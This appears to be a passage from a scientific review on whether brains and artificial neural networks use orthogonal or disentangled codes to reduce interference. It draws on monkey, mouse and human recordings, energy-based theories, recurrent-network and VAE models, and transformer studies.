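The researchers applied this to 929 neurons from five brain areas involved in reward. In each area, 10 to 19 percent of neurons combined an offer's value and side in a way that was not simply additive. A classifier trained to distinguish high from low offers on the left also worked on the right, about as well as the theory predicted.

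The codes were most separate in the posterior cingulate cortex, the only area whose value directions didn't overlap significantly. At the other extreme, the ventral striatum showed no significant departure from the rectangle, and Johnston and colleagues suggest that it specialises in abstract value. However, another of their tests found that its left and right directions differed by more than noise. They also had fewer neurons from that area than from any other, so a small departure would have been hard to detect.

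The theory's prediction about misbinding is harder to check than its prediction about transfer, because the offers appeared one at a time and the researchers had to calculate the swap rate from responses to single offers instead of observing it directly. When the second offer appeared, the monkey had to remember the first, and the directions for the remembered and current values showed no significant overlap in any area. This finding is not informative for the ventral striatum, where the researchers could not decode the remembered value. The separation between remembered and current values resembles the way a sound's code rotates in mouse auditory cortex as the sound becomes a memory.

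### Overlap and bad choices

Recording sessions with more overlap tended to have more bad choices, which misbinding would explain, but the link was weak. In the earlier version of the study, Johnston and colleagues reported correlations of 0.15 to 0.21 in three areas, so overlap accounted for about 2 to 4 percent of the variation in errors. The link appeared during the delays after the offers but not while an offer was on the screen.

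In the later version, Johnston and colleagues trained a classifier on trials with good choices to tell which side had the better offer, then applied it to trials on which the monkey chose the worse offer. In two of three brain areas, the classifier's evidence for the correct side was weaker on these trials. A classifier for whether the first or second offer was better showed no significant change. They conclude that the monkeys' errors involved confusion about which side an offer was on, not about the order of the offers.

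The monkey's upcoming eye movement could produce the same result. On the training trials, the monkey always chose the better side, so a classifier could have learned to detect the choice rather than which side was better. On error trials, the choice signal would indicate the wrong side. That signal wouldn't necessarily affect the classifier for order.

Johnston and colleagues also predicted more errors when both offers were high or both were low, because the population distinguished such pairs less well. The monkeys did make more errors on these trials, even when the difference in expected value was the same. This result links the geometry more closely to behaviour, but it doesn't show that swaps caused the errors.

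### Abstract codes in the human hippocampus

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Walters (2020) describes a study by Silvia Bernardi and colleagues that found abstract codes in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. The format of these codes lets what is learned in one situation apply in another.

Human recordings also contain abstract codes. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, while 25 patients looked at 100 pictures from ten categories. Classifiers trained on the responses to some pictures could identify the categories of other pictures. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, report that single neurons in the same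 region did not change their responses with context. Such neurons would support transfer between contexts but would not help to distinguish them.

The patients who chased prey in a video game had to generalise between the positions of player and prey while keeping those positions separate. Chericoni and colleagues give the example of a child playing tag who sees a friend slip on mud and avoids the same spot. The child has to apply what happened at her friend's position to her own without confusing the two. Of the 726 hippocampal neurons recorded, 29 percent tracked the player's position, 26 percent the prey that the player went on to catch, and 19 percent the prey that escaped. Many neurons tracked more than one of these, and there was no sign of separate groups.

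These maps had low alignment indices, so they were mostly separate but still related. A linear formula used the player's map to predict about 29 percent of the variation in the caught prey's map at positions left out of the fitting. The formula linking the two prey maps predicted 85 percent.

This kind of relation could let another brain area translate between the maps. But two maps that vary smoothly across the same screen will be linearly related to some extent even if they have nothing else in common. Comparing them with shuffled maps doesn't rule out this explanation if the shuffling also removes the smoothness.

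The direct tests of transfer have a similar problem. A left-right classifier for the player's position also worked for the caught prey, but was partly reversed for the escaped prey. A classifier for where patients were looking was 79 percent accurate for the player's position and 62 percent accurate for the caught prey, but no better than chance for the escaped prey. The game could explain some of these results. A player about to catch one prey is near it, probably looking at it, and may often be on the opposite side of the screen from the other. If so, the same activity would count as "left" for the player and the caught prey but as "right" for the escaped prey. Trials in which these positions varied independently would give a clearer answer.

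### Reusing parts of a task

Tasks often share some parts and differ in others. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys on three tasks with overlapping parts:

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked to answer |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | shape | upper left or lower right |
| C1 | colour | upper left or lower right |
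| C2 | colour | upper right or lower left |

The monkeys had to work out from their rewards which task applied. In lateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to read colour in one colour task also worked in the other, even though the two tasks required different eye movements. A classifier for eye movement transferred between S1 and C1 in all five recorded areas. The colour classifier transferred less well in three of the other areas, and not significantly in the striatum.

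During C1, information about colour appeared in the shared colour code about 63 milliseconds before information about the response appeared in the shared response code. From trial to trial, the strength of the colour information predicted the strength of the response information, but only for the pair of eye movements that the current task used. So the prefrontal cortex seems to keep one code for colour and change which response that code leads to. The irrelevant feature was also represented more weakly, as in the tree task.

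People can often follow a new combination of familiar rules correctly on the first attempt. The review *Cognitive Control* (2024) describes brain scans in which classifiers could identify the parts of a task from activity in lateral prefrontal cortex, whether the combination was practised or new.

Artificial networks show a similar division. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) trained 20 networks on five choice tasks at once. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth used a subspace nearly orthogonal to the others. It presented the options one after another, so the network had to remember them.

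### When reuse helps and when it hurts

Reuse can speed up learning. In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, three monkeys learned which of two buttons to press for each of two new pictures, then repeated this with further pairs. In premotor cortex, a classifier trained to decode the decision on the first pair also worked on later pairs. A classifier trained to decode which picture was shown failed even when the first pair came back. The stimulus and decision subspaces were closer to perpendicular than in shuffled data, which may be why new pictures didn't disturb the decision code.

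The monkeys generally learned later pairs faster. But when the experimenters reversed the rule for the first pair, two monkeys took longer to learn the reversed rule than they had taken to learn the original, and the neural activity no longer matched the old decision code. Across tasks and sessions, these two monkeys learned faster when they reused the code more, and reuse explained about half of the variation in each monkey's learning speed. Each correlation had only nine data points, though, and three came from the reversed task. Reuse was low and learning was slow in that task, so it may account for much of the relationship.

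Gradient projection keeps new learning away from old directions, but these monkeys seem to have benefited from reusing an old direction, as long as the new task was consistent with the old one.

More overlap can also go with better performance in mice. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) trained mice to compare two tones separated by a delay, then wait through a second delay before licking if the tones matched. The mice had to remember a tone during the first delay and whether to lick during the second. A classifier trained to decode the tone from medial prefrontal activity in the first delay could also decode the upcoming choice in the second. Mice performed better when the two memory codes were more closely aligned.

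The gambling monkeys showed the opposite relationship, choosing better when their codes overlapped less. Timing may explain the difference. The monkeys had to hold two values at once, so overlap could make them swap the two. The mice no longer needed the first tone after comparing it with the second, so they could use the same directions for the decision without confusing it with the tone. However, both results are correlations.

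### Targets and distractors

An animal searching for something has to represent its target and a conspicuous distractor at the same time, so perpendicular codes should be useful. Sapountzis, Antoniadou and Gregoriou (2025) tested this in *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction*. Two monkeys searched for a target among eight items, and in some displays one distractor stood out by its colour. The researchers recorded from the frontal eye field and the lateral intraparietal area, which both help direct attention and eye movements.

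The researchers looked for two orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces, one for the target's location and one for the distractor's. Each captured more than 80 percent of the variance for its own location. But each also captured some of the variance for the other location, 17 or 18 percent in the frontal eye field and 12 or 13 percent in the parietal area. A classifier could decode each location from the other's subspace, so the overlap contained real information. They conclude that the two codes are largely independent but not orthogonal.

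The overlap may be no greater than chance. In a population whose activity spans 30 dimensions, for example, a random five-dimensional subspace captures 17 percent of the variance on average. The result rules out perfect separation, but it doesn't show whether the brain has separated the two locations more than random coding would.

The monkeys ignored the distractor well despite the overlap. Their first eye movement went to it on about 1.5 percent of trials, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random search. They even found the target faster when a distractor stood out, presumably because they could rule out one of the eight items.

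Suppression may explain how they managed this without orthogonal codes. Halving the distractor's signal also halves its leak into an uncorrected readout. Responses in the frontal eye field were about 11 percent weaker for the conspicuous distractor than for ordinary ones, and weaker responses to distractors went with faster searches. The parietal area's codes were more separate, but its responses to distractors showed no such link with search speed.

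## How far the analogy between brains and networks holds

The argument from brains to networks has three premises:

1. Brains encode competing information along orthogonal directions.
2. They do so because it reduces interference.
3. Artificial networks face the same problem under similar constraints.

People conclude from these premises that we should expect networks to develop orthogonal codes as they learn, and also that designers should build orthogonality into networks. The two conclusions need separate evidence, because enforcing orthogonal codes may add nothing if training already produces them.

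Brains often use orthogonal codes, but not always. Bayones and colleagues treat orthogonal coding as an organising principle of cognition, though they say only that the brain *can* express variables in nearly orthogonal dimensions. The codes for a plan and a movement are nearly orthogonal, but the codes for the values of two gambles overlap in most of the areas studied.

The claim that brains and networks separate factors for the same reason is weaker. No experiment described so far changed the angle between two codes in a brain and then measured behaviour. Unrelated directions in a large population of neurons are also nearly perpendicular by chance, and there is at least one other reason for a brain to separate factors.

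### Separating factors to save energy

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, start from the facts that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. They prove that, in a simple linear setting, the code that uses the least energy has each neuron represent at most one factor.

Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that follows e₁ needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing rate from going negative. A neuron that follows 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a baseline of 1.4, because the sum can fall to −0.8 − 0.6. The energy is the average squared firing rate, which equals the variance plus the squared baseline.

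| Code | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | e₁ + 1 | e₂ + 1 | 2.67 |
| Mixed | 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4 | 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + 1.4 | 4.59 |

The mixed code uses 72 percent more energy, although both codes have the same variance. In the mixed code, the factors' directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These are orthogonal, so a linear readout can recover either factor without interference from the other. Since both codes avoid interference, the reason to prefer the separate code is that it uses less energy. If a brain separates factors to save energy, orthogonality is a by-product, because directions that use different neurons are always orthogonal.

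A second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the factors. It assumes that the factors affect the data in perpendicular directions, which is roughly true of random mixtures with many observations. Whittington and colleagues later corrected the theorem by adding two assumptions it needs, that the code is a linear function of the factors and that the size of the readout weights is fixed.

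In simulations, small linear networks separated factors only when they combined non-negative activity with penalties on both activity and weights. In deeper networks with nonlinear data, only the later layers separated the factors.

### Which combinations can occur

The proofs assume independent factors, but Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that independence is not necessary. The baseline depends on the lowest value a neuron's input can reach, so modularity depends most on which extreme combinations of factors occur.

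A neuron that follows the sum of two uncorrelated factors, each with a minimum of −1, needs a baseline of 2 if both factors can reach −1 together. The square of that baseline is 4. Two separate neurons need baselines of 1 each, and their squares add up to only 2, so separating the factors takes less energy. But if the factors are never both low, and their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1.2. Its square is 1.44, so mixing takes less energy.

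The exact condition also includes the correlations between factors, so the paper's title is a little too strong. But if every combination of extreme values occurs, the best code represents the factors separately even when they are correlated. This requirement is close to factorised support, the condition that Simon and colleagues used to identify factors from data, although their proof does not involve energy.

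Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. With non-negative activity and energy penalties, the hidden layer separated these two factors when they were independent. When extreme combinations were removed from the training data, units mixed the factors. Units mixed them less when the factors were equally dependent but the extreme combinations were kept. They found the same pattern in two other tasks.

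The theory may also explain a puzzle about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Their firing pattern shifted towards rewarded places in one experiment but not in another. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to which combinations of place and reward could occur in each experiment. This explanation is plausible, but they were explaining results they already knew, which is easier than predicting new ones.

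### Networks that do the monkeys' memory task

The most direct support for the descriptive conclusion comes from training networks on tasks that animals have done. In one task, a monkey saw two coloured squares, waited, and then saw a cue showing which square mattered. After another wait, it reported that square's colour by looking at a colour wheel. In its prefrontal cortex, the activity patterns for the colours at each location formed a ring in a plane. The two planes were perpendicular before the cue. After the cue, the planes for the cued colours were parallel and matching colours lined up, so a single readout could decode the cued colour from either location.

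In *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023) trained 30 recurrent networks on an equivalent task, with no penalty on the angles between the planes. The planes were again about 90 degrees apart before the cue and about 6 degrees apart after it.

The researchers measured these angles in three dimensions, where two planes always share a line, so their alignment index is more informative. The index would be 0.5 for two rings in planes that meet at a right angle along a line, and 0 for fully orthogonal planes. The networks averaged 0.26 before the cue and 0.63 after it, so the codes were mostly separate at first and overlapped much more later.

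The separation was partly present before training. The two colours entered the network through different input units, and untrained networks kept them apart, with an index near 0. Halfway through training, however, the planes were parallel both before and after the cue, with an index close to 1 before it. The networks then learned to separate them again.

The error at that stage suggests why. It had levelled off at about half its initial value, roughly what a network would score by reporting the average of the two colours and ignoring the cue. To reduce the error further, the network had to store which colour was where.

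The parallel planes also depended on the task, appearing only when the network had to remember the cued colour for at least three time steps after the cue. If the cue was sometimes wrong, the planes did not become parallel until a later signal showed which colour to report. The networks rotated only one of the planes and left the other roughly in place, whereas both codes changed in the monkeys.

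Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, avoided the problem of separate inputs by showing their networks two tilted lines, one after the other, through the same input units. The networks later reported both orientations. Each orientation needs a ring of activity states, because a line turned by 180 degrees looks the same. The activity used about two dimensions after the first line and about four after the second, with the two rings in nearly orthogonal planes. These planes were not orthogonal early in training. Many units also changed their preferred orientation after the first line, which kept the second line from overwriting the memory of the first.

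The output format partly explains this orthogonality. The network had to report the sine and cosine of twice each line's angle, and reading out these four numbers linearly takes four dimensions. But the planes don't have to be at right angles for this, and another output format gave a similar result. When the network also had to report whether the second line was clockwise from the first, the planes became somewhat less orthogonal. The best angle between the planes therefore seems to depend on whether the task treats the two items separately or compares them.

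These experiments support the descriptive conclusion for small recurrent networks that do the same tasks as animals. Researchers also use such networks to explain why brains have this geometry, as Bayones and colleagues recommend. But if researchers use the networks as evidence that interference shaped the brain's code, they can't also use that code as independent evidence about what networks should do.

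### Face neurons and variational autoencoders

Other researchers compared brains with networks that had never done the animals' task. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain while the monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. The researchers trained β-VAEs on the same photographs and asked whether a single latent variable could account for each neuron's responses. One neuron's responses, for example, mainly followed a latent variable for smiling.

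The alignment score is high when one latent variable dominates the prediction of a neuron, and low when many contribute equally. The β-VAEs scored higher than every other model tested, including ordinary VAEs, image classifiers and a handcrafted model of faces. They scored about as high as small groups of real neurons did when compared with the whole population. The score fell sharply when the researchers replaced the neurons with linear mixtures of them, so the β-VAEs matched individual neurons and not just the population.

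Across 400 β-VAEs, the alignment score correlated at 0.96 with a measure of disentanglement that needs no labels. These models covered 40 values of β, and β may affect both scores, but the relationship also held among models with the same β.

This is good evidence that the monkeys' neurons and the disentangled models divide up faces in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about orthogonality, because the score rewards axis alignment. It also doesn't show that the brain learns the way a VAE does.

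In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, Soulos and Isik (2024) found no such advantage in human brain scans. Four people each viewed about 8,000 faces. A disentangled VAE predicted activity in two face-selective areas about as well as an ordinary VAE, and some of the disentangled VAE's uninterpretable dimensions also predicted activity.

The two studies don't really conflict. Soulos and Isik predicted each small region of the brain from a weighted sum of all 24 latent variables. Rotating the variables and the weights together gives the same predictions, so this method can't distinguish an axis-aligned code from a rotated one. Each region in a scan also contains many neurons. The scans show that the two VAEs carry similar information about faces, but not how individual neurons divide it up.

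### Where the constraints differ

Brains and networks share some constraints, but often not the ones that these explanations depend on.

**Energy and sign.** Dorrell and colleagues note that machine learning has counterparts to their constraints. ReLU prevents negative activity, and weight decay, a common penalty in training, discourages large weights. But ordinary training doesn't usually penalise activity, and on standard hardware computing a unit generally takes the same work whatever its value. The vectors passed between a transformer's layers can also have negative entries. Without the ban on negative activity, neither code in the two-factor example needs a baseline and both have an energy of 0.67, so under the theory there is no reason to separate the factors.

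Neurons are noisy, but a trained network usually computes almost exactly, so it loses little accuracy when it corrects for overlapping directions. Researchers add noise to some memory models to make them more like brains. Cueva and colleagues found that noise during the waiting periods helped their networks reproduce errors that people make, but the orthogonal planes appeared at various noise levels.

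A recurrent network resembles a brain in that new input arrives in the same units that hold the memory. A transformer has less need to protect a memory from new input, because new tokens don't overwrite its activity for earlier ones, which it can retrieve later through a mechanism called attention. The interference between new input and memory that Libby and Buschman studied in mice therefore doesn't arise in the same form.

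Even recurrent networks can differ from animals in how they handle time. Piwek and colleagues trained some networks with fixed waiting periods. When the length changed, the average error rose from 16 degrees to more than 80, close to the 90 degrees expected from guessing. Networks trained with varied waits performed better. In a three-dimensional summary of those networks, the planes again looked perpendicular before the cue and parallel after it, but in the full space they remained almost orthogonal, with the alignment index rising only from 0.09 to 0.13.

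State space models, a newer type of sequence model, summarise the past in a fixed set of components. Some use polynomials that are orthogonal over time. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* argues that this structure resembles biological memory but covers time scales differently. This orthogonality keeps the components of a signal's history distinct, but it doesn't separate factors such as colour and place.

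### Two transformer results that seem to conflict

Shai and colleagues found that transformers track hidden processes in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Sun and colleagues found that transformers did not develop the orthogonal patterns seen in the mouse hippocampus. If both groups measured the same thing, the second result would cast doubt on the descriptive conclusion.

But Shai and colleagues compared the directions in which separate factors move the activity, while Sun and colleagues compared whole patterns for two values of one factor, the trial type.

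Two simple codes for a pair of on-off factors show how much these measures can differ. The first code has three units with activity (10, ±1, ±1), where unit 2 encodes one factor and unit 3 encodes the other. The second has four units, one for each combination of values, and only one is active at a time.

| Code | Overlap between the two factors' subspaces | Cosine between patterns that differ in one factor |
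|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline, one unit per factor | 0 | 0.98 |
| One unit per combination | 0.5 | 0 |

The first code is perfectly orthogonal by Shai and colleagues' measure, but its patterns are nearly identical. In the second code, all the patterns are orthogonal to each other, but the factors' subspaces share a direction. The second code resembles the joint code that Shai and colleagues' transformers did not use. The orthogonal patterns in the hippocampus are closer to the second code than to the factored code, so a transformer could become more like the hippocampus by factoring less.

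Shai and colleagues' account predicts the overlap that Sun and colleagues found. Shai and colleagues argue that within a factor's subspace, states that lead to similar predictions should have similar activity. In Sun and colleagues' symbol sequences, after the pattern that identifies the trial, the next symbol at every grey position is the same on near and far trials. The trials diverge only when the animal reaches a reward zone, and a transformer can then use attention to retrieve the pattern. Sun and colleagues analysed the last layer before the prediction, where there is little reason for activity to differ between near and far trials along the grey stretches.

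So the two results are compatible. A good test would be to apply both measures to the same transformer, on a task with several independent factors whose values affect the next prediction.

### Network designs taken from brain findings

Even if networks tend to develop the same codes as brains, it doesn't follow that a network with a feature borrowed from brains will outperform a plain one, which is what a designer needs to know.

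Whittington and colleagues made such a comparison on 3D Shapes. They gave a VAE non-negative latent variables and a penalty on its weights. With a strong enough penalty, its MIG was generally higher than that of any β-VAE they trained, and it still reconstructed the images well. Non-negativity alone also improved the β-VAE. But MIG is higher when each factor has its own unit, which these constraints encourage, so the comparison doesn't show that the resulting code is more useful for another task.

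When a standard network learned the two tree-planting tasks one after the other, it ended up treating the first task like the second, an example of catastrophic forgetting. The review by Flesch and colleagues describes another design that avoids this with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. The context signal comes to shut off the units that belong to the other task, so new learning doesn't change their weights. This network developed separate representations for the two tasks.

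The gated network therefore beat the plain baseline when the tasks came in blocks. People learn these tasks better in blocks than when the tasks alternate, and the researchers imitated this by making the network's context signal sluggish. The network then made larger errors after alternating practice, whereas a standard network learns well that way. This makes the sluggish network a better model of people, but an engineer who can shuffle the training data might prefer the standard one. The comparison with the plain baseline also doesn't show whether gating works better than other remedies for forgetting, such as gradient projection.

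The LSTM that Sun and colleagues penalised into hippocampus-like patterns had little performance to gain, because standard networks already predicted the corridor accurately.

Replay is a more successful idea borrowed from neuroscience, and it does not depend on orthogonality. The hippocampus seems to replay recent experiences, which may let the brain mix old and new learning. According to Flesch and colleagues, this idea influenced the designers of an early deep network for Atari games, who stored past game states and replayed them during training. The network learned to play dozens of games better than an expert human. Replay reduces interference by changing the order of the training examples, so the network can still learn whatever angles between its representations suit the task.
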